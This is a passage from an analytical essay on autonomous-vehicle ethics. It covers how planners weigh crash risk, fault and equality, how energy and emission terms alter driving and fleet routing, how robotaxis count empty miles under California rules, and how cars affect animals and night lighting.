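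The car uses this method only in a dilemma, when every action would endanger its passengers, endanger someone else or break a traffic law. In the paper's example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. Under the profile "risk-averse altruism", it protects the person with the highest rank, here the pedestrian, unless that would risk severe injury to its passengers. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless that would severely injure someone of higher rank.

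At 54 km/h, the altruistic car runs over the pedestrian because hitting the wall or the other vehicle could severely injure its passengers. The egoistic car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic one hits the pedestrian. These results follow from the definitions, but a passenger who chose "altruism" would probably be appalled if the car ran over a pedestrian at 54 km/h.

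Evans and colleagues do not prescribe a particular ranking. Their example ranks the young above the old, which the German rules forbid, and they acknowledge that such rules may leave only broad categories such as pedestrian and cyclist. They also discuss a problem that Goodall raised about motorcyclists. Programming a car to hit a rider with a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, gives people a reason not to wear one. But programming it to hit a rider without a helmet instead seems to punish that person for breaking the law.

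Ranking claims has one advantage over averaging risks because, like strict priority, the theory does not let many people's small claims add up to outweigh one person's large claim. The proposed software departs from the theory when it compares groups, by favouring the group with more high-ranking members. Like the German rule for unavoidable crashes, the method also starts too late to affect the car's speed.

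### Should fault reduce protection?

The responsibility term is the most disputed part of the Munich planner. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for holding a road user responsible: breaking traffic rules, creating more danger by using a heavy vehicle, and having had more room to avoid the crash, like a driver who runs into the car in front. To detect rule-breaking, the software calculates the area that each road user can reach physically and legally. Anyone who would be hit outside that area may get a higher responsibility score. The increase can depend on the violation, and the researchers leave its size open.

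They give two reasons for the term. It seems unfair for careful people to bear a risk that someone else created. And if pedestrians know that automated cars will always stop for them, some may step out in front of the cars on purpose. The second reason holds only if people know that the car will protect them less, which manufacturers would probably be reluctant to advertise.

Even a moderate score can change what the car does. Suppose the cyclist in the example has no lights and gets a score of 0.5, and the responsibility term is averaged, as it should be. On total risk alone, the close pass now has a cost of 0.00275 and the wide pass 0.00325, so the car would pass closely. Any score above 0.25 has this effect. With the equality term included, the wide pass still has the lower cost, but the largest delay cost the car will accept to stay behind the cyclist falls from 0.0045 to 0.0035.

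The penalty can also be far out of proportion to the fault. Crossing a road in the wrong place is usually punished with a small fine at most, but here it could increase a person's chance of being killed. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software could have given her risk less weight for that reason. A child who runs after a ball breaks the same rule. Most people would excuse the child because of age, but software that isn't allowed to consider age can't. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

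One of the Dresden test scenes also suggests a practical objection to the responsibility term. A driver who should have given way turned into the main road in front of the automated car. EthicAR, which has no responsibility term, gave way and kept the risk low, while the standard version and the one without prioritised replay crashed. A single scene is weak evidence, but a careful driver has to allow for other people's mistakes, and giving less weight to the people who make them reduces the calculated benefit of slowing down. The Munich simulations left the term out, so nobody has shown that it is harmless.

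Two of the Munich researchers later proposed a model that doesn't give people less protection for breaking a rule. In *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) multiply each person's risk by a factor for the type of road user, using the word "valence" as Evans and colleagues do. Their illustrative factors are 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles. With these factors, a passenger's risk counts the same as a pedestrian's when it is twice as large. They justify this by arguing that drivers choose an activity that endangers others, while pedestrians and cyclists pose much less danger.

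This seems fairer than judging individual behaviour in a fraction of a second, and it is much easier to calculate. But the harm estimate already gives unprotected people a higher risk, so the factor protects them a second time, which Poszler and colleagues intend. If the software counts a motorcycle as a motor vehicle, a motorcyclist would also get the lowest factor despite having hardly more protection than a cyclist. And someone who can't walk far and depends on a driverless taxi hasn't chosen to endanger others in quite the way a driver has.

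### Who chooses the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend final weights or a maximum acceptable risk. They wrote that different countries, cultures or even individuals might want different values, and that all road users should agree on them. Two years later, Poszler and colleagues also left the weights and thresholds open. Leaving them open is honest, since engineers have no special authority to decide how much danger a cyclist should face. But a car can't drive until someone sets these values, so the manufacturer will set them if nobody else does.

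Equal weights are not a neutral default either. In the cyclist example, raising the weight on equality from 1 to 3 would increase the maximum delay penalty the car accepts before overtaking from 0.0045 to 0.0065. Doubling both weights instead would increase it to 0.009 without changing the balance between total risk and equality. If each second of waiting adds 0.0001 to the penalty, the car would then wait up to 90 seconds instead of 45. The overall size of the risk weights therefore determines how much delay the car accepts for safety, even if every ethical principle has the same weight.

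Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the choice of principles itself. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the objection is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. Levelling down is an example of such a conflict, between equality and total risk. In the planner's defence, people also hold conflicting principles, and weights are a way to compromise. But a weighted sum gives an answer in every case, even when someone who believed in the original principles would reject it.

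Surveys can help engineers choose weights. Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied how people in Germany would distribute risk on the road in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Even when respondents imagined themselves as passengers, they accepted a higher chance of a collision if this made a more severe collision less likely for others. This is encouraging because earlier research on unavoidable crashes had found that people wanted others to buy cars that minimise total harm but were less willing to ride in one. However, accepting a risk is easier in a survey than in traffic. Engineers also can't determine from a general willingness to take on some risk whether the weight on equality should be 0.3 or 3.

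### Harm without a collision

The risk cost in all these systems counts only injuries to people in crashes. When Evans and colleagues calculate the harm of hitting a wall, they count the passengers' injuries but assign zero harm to the wall itself, and they explicitly disregard the value of a tree or a monument. The Munich planner also assigns zero harm to a collision that hurts no human. A hedgehog on the road would affect the risk cost only if hitting or avoiding it endangered a person.

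The risk cost also excludes exhaust, because it covers only harm from collisions. Engineers can add an energy term beside comfort and mobility, but the Munich planner would ignore it whenever no valid trajectory was available. That is reasonable in an emergency lasting a second or two. Even in ordinary driving, when the planner would use the term, exhaust would count as a matter of efficiency rather than as a danger to the people who breathe it.

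Designers could count exhaust as a small risk to everyone nearby, but the existing formula, which averages risk across people, would handle this badly. If a trajectory exposes each of 1,000 residents to a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the total is one expected death per million trips. The average is still one in a billion, the same as if only ten people lived on the street. The planner would have to add up these risks instead of averaging them, and the car would need to know how many people live in nearby buildings, which its sensors can't see into.

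## Building lower emissions into driving, routing and fleets

An energy term in the planner's cost function can reduce emissions, but a single manoeuvre accounts for very little of a car's emissions. They depend more on what powers the car, how much electricity its computers draw, which route it takes and how far it drives with nobody on board. Different people usually make these decisions, and the choices of some can easily cancel out the savings made by others.

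### An energy term in the planner

To add energy to a cost function, engineers estimate how much fuel or electricity each candidate trajectory would use, convert the estimate into a score and give the score a weight. In the opening example, with Mosaic's weights, the car stayed behind the cyclist because waiting scored 0.857 and overtaking 0.850. Suppose the engineers add an energy score with a weight of 2. The car has a petrol engine that runs inefficiently at the cyclist's speed, so waiting gets 0.8 for energy and overtaking gets 0.9. The averages become

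waiting = (12.0 + 2 × 0.8) / 16 = 0.850

overtaking = (11.9 + 2 × 0.9) / 16 = 0.856

Because the engineers wanted cleaner air, the car now overtakes and puts the cyclist in more danger. The engineers could prevent this by having the car compare energy use only among trajectories that already leave the cyclist enough room and keep every other risk below a fixed limit.

Saving energy conflicts with safety much less at traffic lights. Suppose a two-tonne car is 300 metres from a red light that will turn green in 30 seconds. At 50 km/h it would arrive after 22 seconds, stop, and then accelerate from a standstill. If it slows to 36 km/h immediately, it reaches the light as it turns green and keeps about 100 kilojoules of kinetic energy that it would lose in a full stop. A petrol engine that turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion would emit about 29 grams of carbon dioxide to replace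 that energy. An electric car that recovers 60% of its braking energy would save only about 40 kilojoules by slowing early. The passenger loses no time in either car, and a driver behind gets an earlier, gentler warning than a late stop would give.

*InterSim* (2026) tested a rule of this kind in a driving simulator. The software uses the car's speed, its distance from the light and the light's timing to calculate when the car would arrive at its present speed, then sets an arrival time and an acceleration. The researchers compared 70 trips by the software with 70 by seven people with different driving styles, over the 300 metres before the light. They estimated energy use and emissions with an open-source model, MOVESTAR, which can't show whether the software caused more close calls. Measuring only up to the light may understate the benefit, because a car that has stopped burns its extra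 fuel after that point.

The method depends on knowing when the light will change. Some lights respond to arriving traffic, and *Robustness and Resilience Evaluation of Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections* (2026) cites earlier work on such lights and on uncertain timing. If the light is red when the prediction was green, the car still has to brake late. Another mistake is to speed up to catch a green light. A car 300 metres from a light with 20 seconds of green left would miss it at 50 km/h but catch it at 54, and an energy term would favour 54 unless a firm speed limit ruled it out.

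Road authorities can also adjust traffic lights to suit the cars, as *InterSim* suggests. Longer green lights on a main road would save fuel, but pedestrians would wait longer to cross it, and some would probably cross on red.

### Propulsion, computers and sensors

The choice of engine affects emissions more than any driving style. An electric car has no tailpipe emissions, so its carbon emissions depend on the grid. *Reusing Spare Vehicle Computing Capacity* (2026) gives average grid emissions of 19.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in France, 242 in the EU, 369 in the United States and 581 in China. An electric car that uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre therefore causes about 4 grams per kilometre in France, 74 in the United States and 116 in China, compared with perhaps 170 for a typical petrol car.

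The computers that automate driving also use energy. Tesla's driver-assistance computers have drawn 70 to 150 watts in normal driving, according to *From Smarter to Hungrier* (2026), while estimates for some robotaxi features are 800 to 1,000 watts for computing alone. The paper estimates that another 1,000 watts would be about 5% of a vehicle's energy use. That fits a car on a motorway, where driving takes about 20 kilowatts. In city traffic at 20 km/h, a car with the same energy use per kilometre (0.2 kilowatt-hours) would need only 4 kilowatts to drive, so the computers would add 25%. A 1,000-watt computer that runs for 12 hours a day in a robotaxi uses 4,380 kilowatt-hours a year, which causes about 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in the United States and 86 kilograms in France.

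Engineers can reduce this load by using fewer sensors at once. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates lidar as demanding in both power and computing. Cameras need little power themselves but a lot of computing, and radar needs moderate power and little computing. The paper recommends switching sensors on when conditions require them and simplifying the processing when conditions are benign. But the software then has to assess conditions using only the sensors and processing still running, and the road in Tempe would have looked benign until a few seconds before the crash.

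*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) describes software that reduces the energy a car with six cameras and a lidar uses for sensing and driving, while holding perception at a specified accuracy. This constraint explicitly puts accuracy ahead of saving energy, but an average accuracy can hide mistakes concentrated on particular road users. A system could meet it by detecting nearly every lorry but missing more of the distant cyclists.

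A rough calculation suggests that designers should rarely accept any loss of safety to save power. Suppose switching off a sensor saves 100 watts. Over an hour on the American grid, that saves 1.5 cents of electricity (at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour) and 37 grams of carbon dioxide, worth 0.7 cents at $200 a tonne. At the official American value of a statistical life, the total benefit of 2.2 cents equals the cost of about 1.6 added deaths per billion hours. The EU's indicative limit is one death per 10 million hours, or 100 per billion, so for a car at that limit, a 1.6% rise in risk would cancel the whole benefit. More efficient chips would save the same power without this trade-off.

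### Speed and following distance

On a fast road, driving more slowly benefits both human life and the environment. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 110 to 100 km/h cuts the energy lost to it by 17% per kilometre. Under the fourth-power rule in the motorway example, the same change cuts deaths per kilometre by 32%.

The agreement can end at low speeds, partly because of the computers. They draw the same power however slowly the car moves, so each kilometre takes more of it:

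computing energy per metre = computer power / speed

For a car with a drag area of 0.7 square metres and a drivetrain that is 85% efficient, the steady speed that uses the least energy is about 17 km/h if the electronics draw 100 watts and about 36 km/h if they draw 1,000 watts. At the higher draw, an energy term would favour 36 km/h over 20 outside a school. But driving 300 metres past the school at 20 km/h would cause only about 1.4 grams more carbon dioxide on the American grid, too little under any sensible weighting to justify the added danger to a child from driving faster.

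Saving fuel and keeping people safe are harder to reconcile in platoons, where lorries drive close together. The ones behind meet less air resistance, and road tests have generally found fuel savings of several per cent that shrink as the gap grows. If two lorries travel at 80 km/h with 10 metres between them, the second covers that gap in less than half a second, so it can't rely on a human driver and must receive the first one's braking signal by radio. If the signal takes 0.1 seconds and both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by only 2.2 metres. But if the first lorry brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the second, with a heavier load or worn brakes, manages only 5, the second needs another 8.2 metres to stop. It would hit the first lorry, which would already have stopped, at about 8 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would hit the first lorry while both were still moving, at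 a relative speed of about 17 km/h.

A gap of 20 metres would prevent both crashes but lose some of the fuel saving. Designers could instead keep the full saving by putting the lorry with the weakest brakes in front. The gap also affects people in other vehicles, because lorries travelling close together may leave no room for a driver joining from a slip road.

### Routes that count other people's delay

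Routing software usually looks for the fastest route for its own passenger, and a large fleet that does this can slow everyone else down. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy in simulations of two real road networks, Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. For Ingolstadt, 1,035 simulated human drivers each chose among four routes for 300 days, until their habits settled. The researchers then replaced some of them with automated cars, which learned their routes by trial and error over 10,000 days, and measured the results over 100 more.

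Each automated car tried to maximise

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay to others)

To measure how much that car delayed others, the researchers ran the same day again without it and added up the changes in everyone else's travel time. The weight β sets how much this delay counts. With 40% automated cars, travel times in Ingolstadt changed as follows compared with days when only humans drove (figures for a weight of 0.2 are approximate).

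| Weight β | Human drivers | Automated cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | 1.0% longer | 2.5% shorter | 0.4% shorter |

Human drivers did better when the automated cars gave a small weight to other people's delay, though they were still worse off than before the automated cars came. Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the automated cars gain from behaving socially, but the gain is only 0.05 percentage points and results vary by about 0.7 between runs, so it is safer to say that the automated cars lost nothing.

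Oddly, a higher weight made the total worse. With β at 1, each car's reward equals its full effect on everyone's travel time, which in principle is what a city would want it to account for. The cars probably learned badly. The delay term adds up small changes in a thousand other trips, so at a high weight, noise may obscure what a car could learn from its own journey.

The burden also fell unevenly when only some cars received the social reward. To save computation, the researchers gave it to just the 10% of automated cars whose routes mattered most. Those cars were 0.2% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the selfish automated cars were 4.2% faster. A passenger who knew this would have a reason to choose a company with selfish cars, much as Gogoll and Müller predicted for personal ethics settings.

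The study measured travel time, not emissions, and a quicker route can be a dirtier one if it is longer or faster. Emissions could enter in the same way:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay to others) − γ × (added emissions)

Added emissions are what all vehicles emit on a day with the car minus what they emit on the same day without it. In an invented example, route A takes 10 minutes, delays others by 4 minutes in total and adds 900 grams of carbon dioxide. Route B takes 11 minutes, delays others by 2 and adds 700 grams. With β, the weight on others' delay, at 0.1 and no emissions term, the total is 10.4 minutes for A and 11.2 for B. If 200 grams count as much as a minute, as they did for the imaginary commuters in the questionnaire, then γ, the weight on each gram, is 0.005. The totals become 14.9 and 14.7, so the car takes B. It would take A if more than 250 grams were needed to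 equal a minute.

This term would matter even for an electric car, because holding up petrol cars makes them emit more. A term for exhaust would also have to include the number of people exposed. Otherwise, the fleet might send cars past a school to save a minute.

### Empty miles and extra trips

Psarou and colleagues kept the number of trips fixed. A real robotaxi service adds driving, because the cars have to reach their passengers and because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

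Waymo has to report its mileage to the state of California, so its empty driving there is on record. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed nearly 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for about 54% of that distance. That share was 36% in the first month and has stayed between 55% and 57% since mid-2025. Earlier research found that cars for services such as Uber and Lyft drove empty for over 40% of their distance, so removing the driver has not made much difference so far.

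Empty driving fell from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, an improvement that the averages don't show. Driving to a confirmed passenger also made up a shrinking share of miles. The miles cars drive while waiting for a request show no clear trend. A company could reduce them by parking its cars between trips, if it can find space.

Dispatch software can also reduce empty driving by making customers wait longer. Suppose one electric car is 2 kilometres from a customer and can arrive in 5 minutes, while another will drop someone off 300 metres away and can arrive in 8. Sending the second car saves 1.7 kilometres of empty driving, or about 126 grams of carbon dioxide on the American grid. If saving 200 grams justifies one minute of waiting, that isn't enough to justify three extra minutes. But the extra driving also adds congestion and some danger to people on the street, which a dispatcher that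 counts only carbon ignores. A limit on deaths per hour of operation wouldn't account for the added danger either, since it allows more deaths the longer the cars drive around empty.

There is much less evidence on whether robotaxis create extra trips or draw people away from public transport. 48 Hills (2024) reported on a study of Uber and Lyft that used an app to track 9,600 people in three Californian regions. Over half of their ride-hailing trips either replaced public transport, walking, cycling or carpooling, or were entirely new (5.8%). San Francisco's congestion report, quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026), says it is "reasonable to expect" that robotaxis are adding traffic in a similar way, but this is inferred from ride-hailing rather than measured.

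Some shifts from public transport to robotaxis could lower emissions. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) argues that robotaxis could compete with suburban and rural services that run rarely and carry few people, and a small electric car may well emit less than a diesel bus with two passengers. But emissions fall only if the bus stops running, which would leave anyone who can't afford a robotaxi without their transport.

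Waymo's own figures avoid the question. On its page *A sustainable way to move*, the company estimates that every 500,000 trips prevent 530 tons of carbon dioxide. Its *Avoided Emissions Methodology* assumes that each passenger would otherwise have taken the same trip with another ride-hailing company, whose cars emit exactly as much as California's target for the year allows. Waymo counts its own emissions as zero. The arithmetic is right:

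500,000 trips × 4.4 miles × 1.5 passengers × 161 grams = 531 tonnes

But the method counts a saving even when the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. With the 1.4 passengers per trip that Abdelhalim found, the total would be 496 tonnes. The target also falls to zero in 2030, so Waymo's calculated savings will then be zero too.

Some evidence supports the assumption. The data company YipitData found that 268 people who began using Waymo's app in late 2025 had taken 72% more Uber trips than people who never used Waymo's app. All of them came from a panel of established Uber riders, though, so the figure can't show how many of Waymo's other customers used to take the bus. Waymo also reports that about 36% of its San Francisco riders have used it to connect to public transport, which would include anyone who did so only once.

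### An efficient car in a dirtier fleet

Suppose electric robotaxis provide 100 trips of 5 kilometres each. Half of them replace trips in the passengers' own petrol cars, at 170 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The other half replace walks and bus rides or are new, and the buses still run. Without the robotaxis, the emissions that the trips could have avoided were

50 × 5 × 170 g = 42.5 kg

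Each robotaxi would normally use 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, but smooth driving cuts this to 0.18. On the American grid it then causes 66 grams per kilometre, well under half as much as the petrol car. To carry passengers for 500 kilometres with 54% of the distance occupied, the fleet has to drive 926:

926 × 0.18 kWh × 369 g = 61.5 kg

Emissions rise by 45%, even though every car in the fleet is cleaner and drives more gently than the cars it replaced. Emissions would fall only if more than 72 of the 100 trips replaced trips in petrol cars.

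The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the 50 petrol trips had been in taxis that drove empty as often as the robotaxis do, they would have emitted 78.7 kilograms, and the new fleet would cut emissions by 22%. Charged from the French grid, the fleet would emit about 3 kilograms. Waymo buys renewable electricity or certificates for it, and would therefore count its emissions as zero. Economists dispute how much new renewable generation such certificates add.

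The choice of electricity contract does not change how far the robotaxis drive. The petrol cars they replaced drove 250 kilometres and the robotaxis drive 926, so the robotaxis would have to be 3.7 times as safe per kilometre to cause the same number of deaths. Their tyres also shed particles over the whole distance.

### California's zero-emission rule

California has the clearest legal requirement for automated cars to be clean. Section 38750 of the California Vehicle Code requires automated vehicles operating under a deployment permit from 1 January 2030 to be zero-emission if they are model year 2031 or later and weigh less than 8,501 pounds fully loaded. Governor Newsom signed the rule in September 2021. Its sponsor, the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted to stop self-driving cars from adding to air pollution. The state's motor vehicle department cannot start writing the regulations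 to implement it before 1 January 2027. The rule does not cover older models or heavier vehicles, such as many driverless delivery vans.

The rule applies only "to the extent authorized by federal law", and that extent is in dispute. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions meant to cancel the waivers that let California set stricter emission standards than the federal government, and the state challenged them in court, FleetOwner reported. In February 2026 a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance a bill that would limit state and local authority over automated vehicles, Smart Cities Dive reported. According to a PolicyRisk summary, states would keep their environmental powers under the bill, but a court might have to decide whether a rule that applies only to automated vehicles counts as environmental.

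A separate programme, the Clean Miles Standard, covers ride-hailing companies. The California Code of Regulations' *Clean Miles Standard Requirements* divide a company's emissions over all its miles, including empty ones, by the miles its passengers travel. The limit is 161 grams per passenger-mile in 2026 and zero from 2030. Empty driving makes the target harder for a petrol fleet to meet, but it doesn't raise an electric fleet's figure because electric cars count as zero-emission.

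Robotaxi companies don't have to meet even this standard, because the state's utilities commission exempted them in 2024. *Decision on Phase 2 Issues for the Clean Miles Standard Program* (2026), a proposed decision on the commission's agenda for September 2026, would continue to exempt them from submitting emissions plans and data and from paying the programme's fee. They are exempt because they own their cars, have no drivers who need help buying electric ones, and generally use electric cars already. Waymo and Zoox supported the exemption. Lyft objected that automated cars have the same environmental impact as its own.

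Lyft has a commercial interest in saying so, but the exemption does remove something useful. The law behind the programme says a company's plan should address, among other things, increasing passenger-miles as a share of total vehicle-miles. Almost exactly this measure has stopped improving at Waymo. California could set a minimum share, but a company might meet it by refusing short trips or customers in distant suburbs. A charge for each empty mile would leave the company free to serve those customers and give it a reason to park empty cars instead of driving them around.

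## Protecting animals, habitats and darkness

Even if autonomous vehicles were electric and rarely drove empty, they would still kill animals and need lit roads at night. Their cost functions seldom include animal deaths or light pollution, and whether they should depends partly on why nature matters.

### For its own sake or for people's

A thing has instrumental value if it is useful for something else, and intrinsic value if it matters for its own sake. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth, who spends his final hours destroying every plant and animal he can reach. No one will be left to miss them, yet most people think he acts wrongly, which suggests that living things matter apart from their use to humans. A critic can object that the story only shows that the man is vicious, but it is hard to see why destroying animals would be vicious if they didn't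 matter.

Philosophers who accept intrinsic value disagree about what has it. Peter Singer has long argued that a being's interests count if it can suffer, whatever its species. Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, point out that the field rarely mentions animals, although AI affects them. Others, such as Holmes Rolston, think that species and ecosystems have intrinsic value beyond that of individual animals.

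If nature matters only because of people, a car should brake for a deer, which can kill its passengers, and for a pet, whose owner would grieve, but it has little reason to brake for a rat. If suffering matters in itself, the rat's pain matters as much as similar pain in a dog. If species matter, designers need to know how rare an animal is. Perhaps 200 Florida panthers survive in the wild, and vehicles are a leading cause of their deaths, so on this view a car should take much more care around panthers than around pigeons.

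The philosopher Bryan Norton argued that people who hold these different views will usually support the same policies. That seems right for large animals. Silva and Calabrese, in *Emerging opportunities for wildlife with sustainable autonomous transportation*, cite estimates that collisions with wildlife injure over 59,000 people a year in the United States and kill more than 440. They also cite an estimate that American traffic kills about 200 million birds a year. But few of those birds endanger anyone in a car, so a designer who cares only about people has little reason to protect them.

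### How size decides which animals count

Suppose a car's lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically, so the gap between them grows by about 3.5 millimetres per metre of distance. The software ignores anything that reflects fewer than two beams, so that the car doesn't brake for litter and leaves. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 42 metres from 80 km/h.

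| Animal | Height | Reflects two beams within | Car stops from 50 km/h | Car stops from 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | 15 cm | 21 m | Yes | No |
| Cat | 25 cm | 36 m | Yes | No |
| Large dog | 60 cm | 86 m | Yes | Yes |

If engineers raised the minimum to three beams to avoid needless stops, perhaps without considering hedgehogs, the car would detect the hedgehog only within 14 metres and could no longer stop for it from 50 km/h. Real cars combine lidar with other sensors and compare successive scans, so their limits differ, but every detector becomes unreliable for objects below a certain size.

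Larger animals can also be hard to detect or locate. Silva and Calabrese describe a detector that took two to three seconds to respond, so it could warn drivers in time only below 35 km/h. Another used thermal cameras and was 89% accurate, but was less reliable for cold-blooded animals. Lidar software that judges distance by where an object touches the ground can misjudge the distance to a hopping kangaroo. Identifying the species would help a car predict what an animal will do, but it takes time. Silva and Calabrese suggest speeding this up by considering only species that live in the area at that time of year.

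Research on how animals respond to these vehicles is also thin. In *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers, excluding purely technical work on detection. Only nine had directly studied encounters between animals and these vehicles. The researchers also collected 39 videos and 11 online discussions. Dogs, deer and large birds appeared often, but hedgehogs did not appear, perhaps because people seldom notice a car hitting one.

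Silva and Calabrese follow Davnall in recommending that a car usually brake in a straight line once it has detected an animal. They write that their approach "guarantees human safety", which no braking rule can do, because a hard stop may cause a crash from behind. A car could brake as hard as the gap behind it safely allows, which would respect the German ethics code's priority of people over animals. But neither the code nor the Moral Machine players' preference for humans over pets determines how small a risk to a person must be before it is worth taking to save a dog.

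### Robotaxis and animals in 2025 and 2026

The best-known victim is KitKat, a shop cat in San Francisco. Waymo said publicly that the cat "darted under our vehicle", according to The Independent. According to the company's more detailed report to NHTSA (2025), the car had stopped at the kerb for passengers late one night in October 2025 when the cat sat down partly under its front corner. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for the cat, which moved further under the car. The pedestrian stepped back, the car drove off, and a rear tyre hit the cat.

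Better detection of animals on the road ahead might not have saved KitKat. The software would have had to keep track of something that had gone under the car and not come out, or treat a person crouching at the bumper as a reason to wait, and either rule could also protect a toddler.

In other cases the car had less time to react. Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025) that an animal, apparently a cat, came out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin, and NHTSA's 2025 records include a similar collision in Phoenix. Driving more slowly past parked vehicles would help in such cases and would also protect children.

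Crash reports to NHTSA are a poor guide to how many animals robotaxis kill. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes damage, injury or death, and does not mention animals. The law treats pets as property, which may be why Waymo reports hitting them. Hitting a wild animal without damaging the car seems to fall outside the definition. Waymo reported collisions with a raccoon (NHTSA, 2026) and a deer (NHTSA records for May 2026) because each led to a vehicle being towed.

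Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 200 million bird deaths a year is about one for every 16,000 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have killed about 17,000 birds. The true number may be much lower on city streets, but Waymo would have had to report few of these deaths. Human drivers rarely report hitting small animals either, so nobody can say with confidence which kind of driver is safer for them.

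Operators can also protect animals by choosing where and when to drive. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need light and contrast. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar and run around the clock, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. If Musk's explanation is complete, Tesla gives up hours of fares every night to protect pets. But poor contrast can also hide a person in dark clothes, so the early closing time probably protects people too.

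Avride, another company testing cars in Austin, began avoiding certain streets near a lake after one of its cars killed a duck, as FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck* reported. This protects ducks only on those streets. One resident said that stopping for animals was "a human thing", but the car had a safety operator behind the wheel, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed*.

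### Nine reasons to value darkness

Traffic also affects animals that cars never hit. Artificial light can disorient migrating birds and draw insects away from feeding. Stone and colleagues base their proposal for darker roads on nine values, each of which implies a duty for lighting designers.

| Value of darkness | Duty |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Light only where and when necessary, to save money |
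| Sustainability | Light only where and when necessary, to save energy and resources |
| Ecological conservation | Protect species, biodiversity and habitats |
| Healthiness | Protect people's physical health |
| Happiness | Promote emotional well-being |
| Connection to nature | Preserve people's connection to the world beyond humans |
| Stellar visibility | Keep the stars visible |
| Heritage and tradition | Preserve the night sky's cultural heritage for future generations |
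| Wonder and beauty | Preserve the beauty of the natural night sky |

The duties are *prima facie*, meaning designers must consider each one but may find that something else outweighs it. Most of the duties benefit people, so someone who thinks nature has only instrumental value could accept nearly all of them.

Stone and colleagues think designers have no moral excuse for failing to reduce the harm from lighting, but don't settle how much light to remove where it makes people safer. They also make a stronger claim, that designers should promote darkness, which means asking whether a road needs lights at all.

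According to 2006 figures cited in the paper, streetlights used 114 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and car park lights used 88. Together they produced over 90% of outdoor lighting. The car park figure is equivalent to about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a year per lamp, which is what a 400-watt lamp uses if it is on for 11 hours a night. Modern LEDs use far less, so switching them off would save less energy than the paper suggests, but it would help wildlife just as much if they are as bright as the old lamps.

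### Dark car parks and motorways

Stone and colleagues start with places where lighting mainly serves drivers. In their first design, people get out at their destination and the car drives itself to an unlit car park. Lights come on only for maintenance, security or emergencies. Owners could convert one section at a time and use barriers, infrared cameras or alarms to deter crime and keep pedestrians out.

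In the second design, drivers hand over control when they enter a motorway and take it back when they leave. Only the slip roads and emergency sites have lights. The cars drive without headlights or brake lights, and passengers might watch the stars through a glass roof. Since human drivers can't see in the dark, every vehicle on the motorway would have to be automated.

Such cars need to drive without human supervision, at least in these settings. They also need detailed maps and sensors, such as lidar, that can detect lane markings, signs, debris and wildlife without visible light. A fleet that relied on ordinary cameras would not meet this requirement, for the same reason that it has trouble detecting grey kittens. Legislators would have to decide what to do about older cars and when to switch off the lights.

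The 2019 paper cited a 2016 forecast that self-parking and motorway systems would exist within ten years, which was about right. In 2022 German regulators approved driverless parking in a garage at Stuttgart Airport, where sensors in the building guide the cars, and in 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on motorways. But Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove past closed ramps into motorway construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

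Robotaxis also drive among pedestrians in cities, which is harder than either of the paper's scenarios. The paper quoted an expert who doubted that cars would drive themselves in all conditions before 2075, a date that now looks too late. But fleets change slowly. If every car sold from 2035 could drive itself and cars lasted 20 years, people would still be driving on motorways in 2055.

### People who still need light

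Street lamps that light up only for human drivers could make roads darker while some people still drive. Suppose 200 vehicles an hour pass a lamp at random times, and each human driver needs its light for 20 seconds. The lamp is on about 43% of the time if half the vehicles have human drivers, and about 5% of the time if only 5% do. Automated cars would have to turn on their own lights near human drivers, and engineers would need to check whether the switching disturbs animals more than a steady light.

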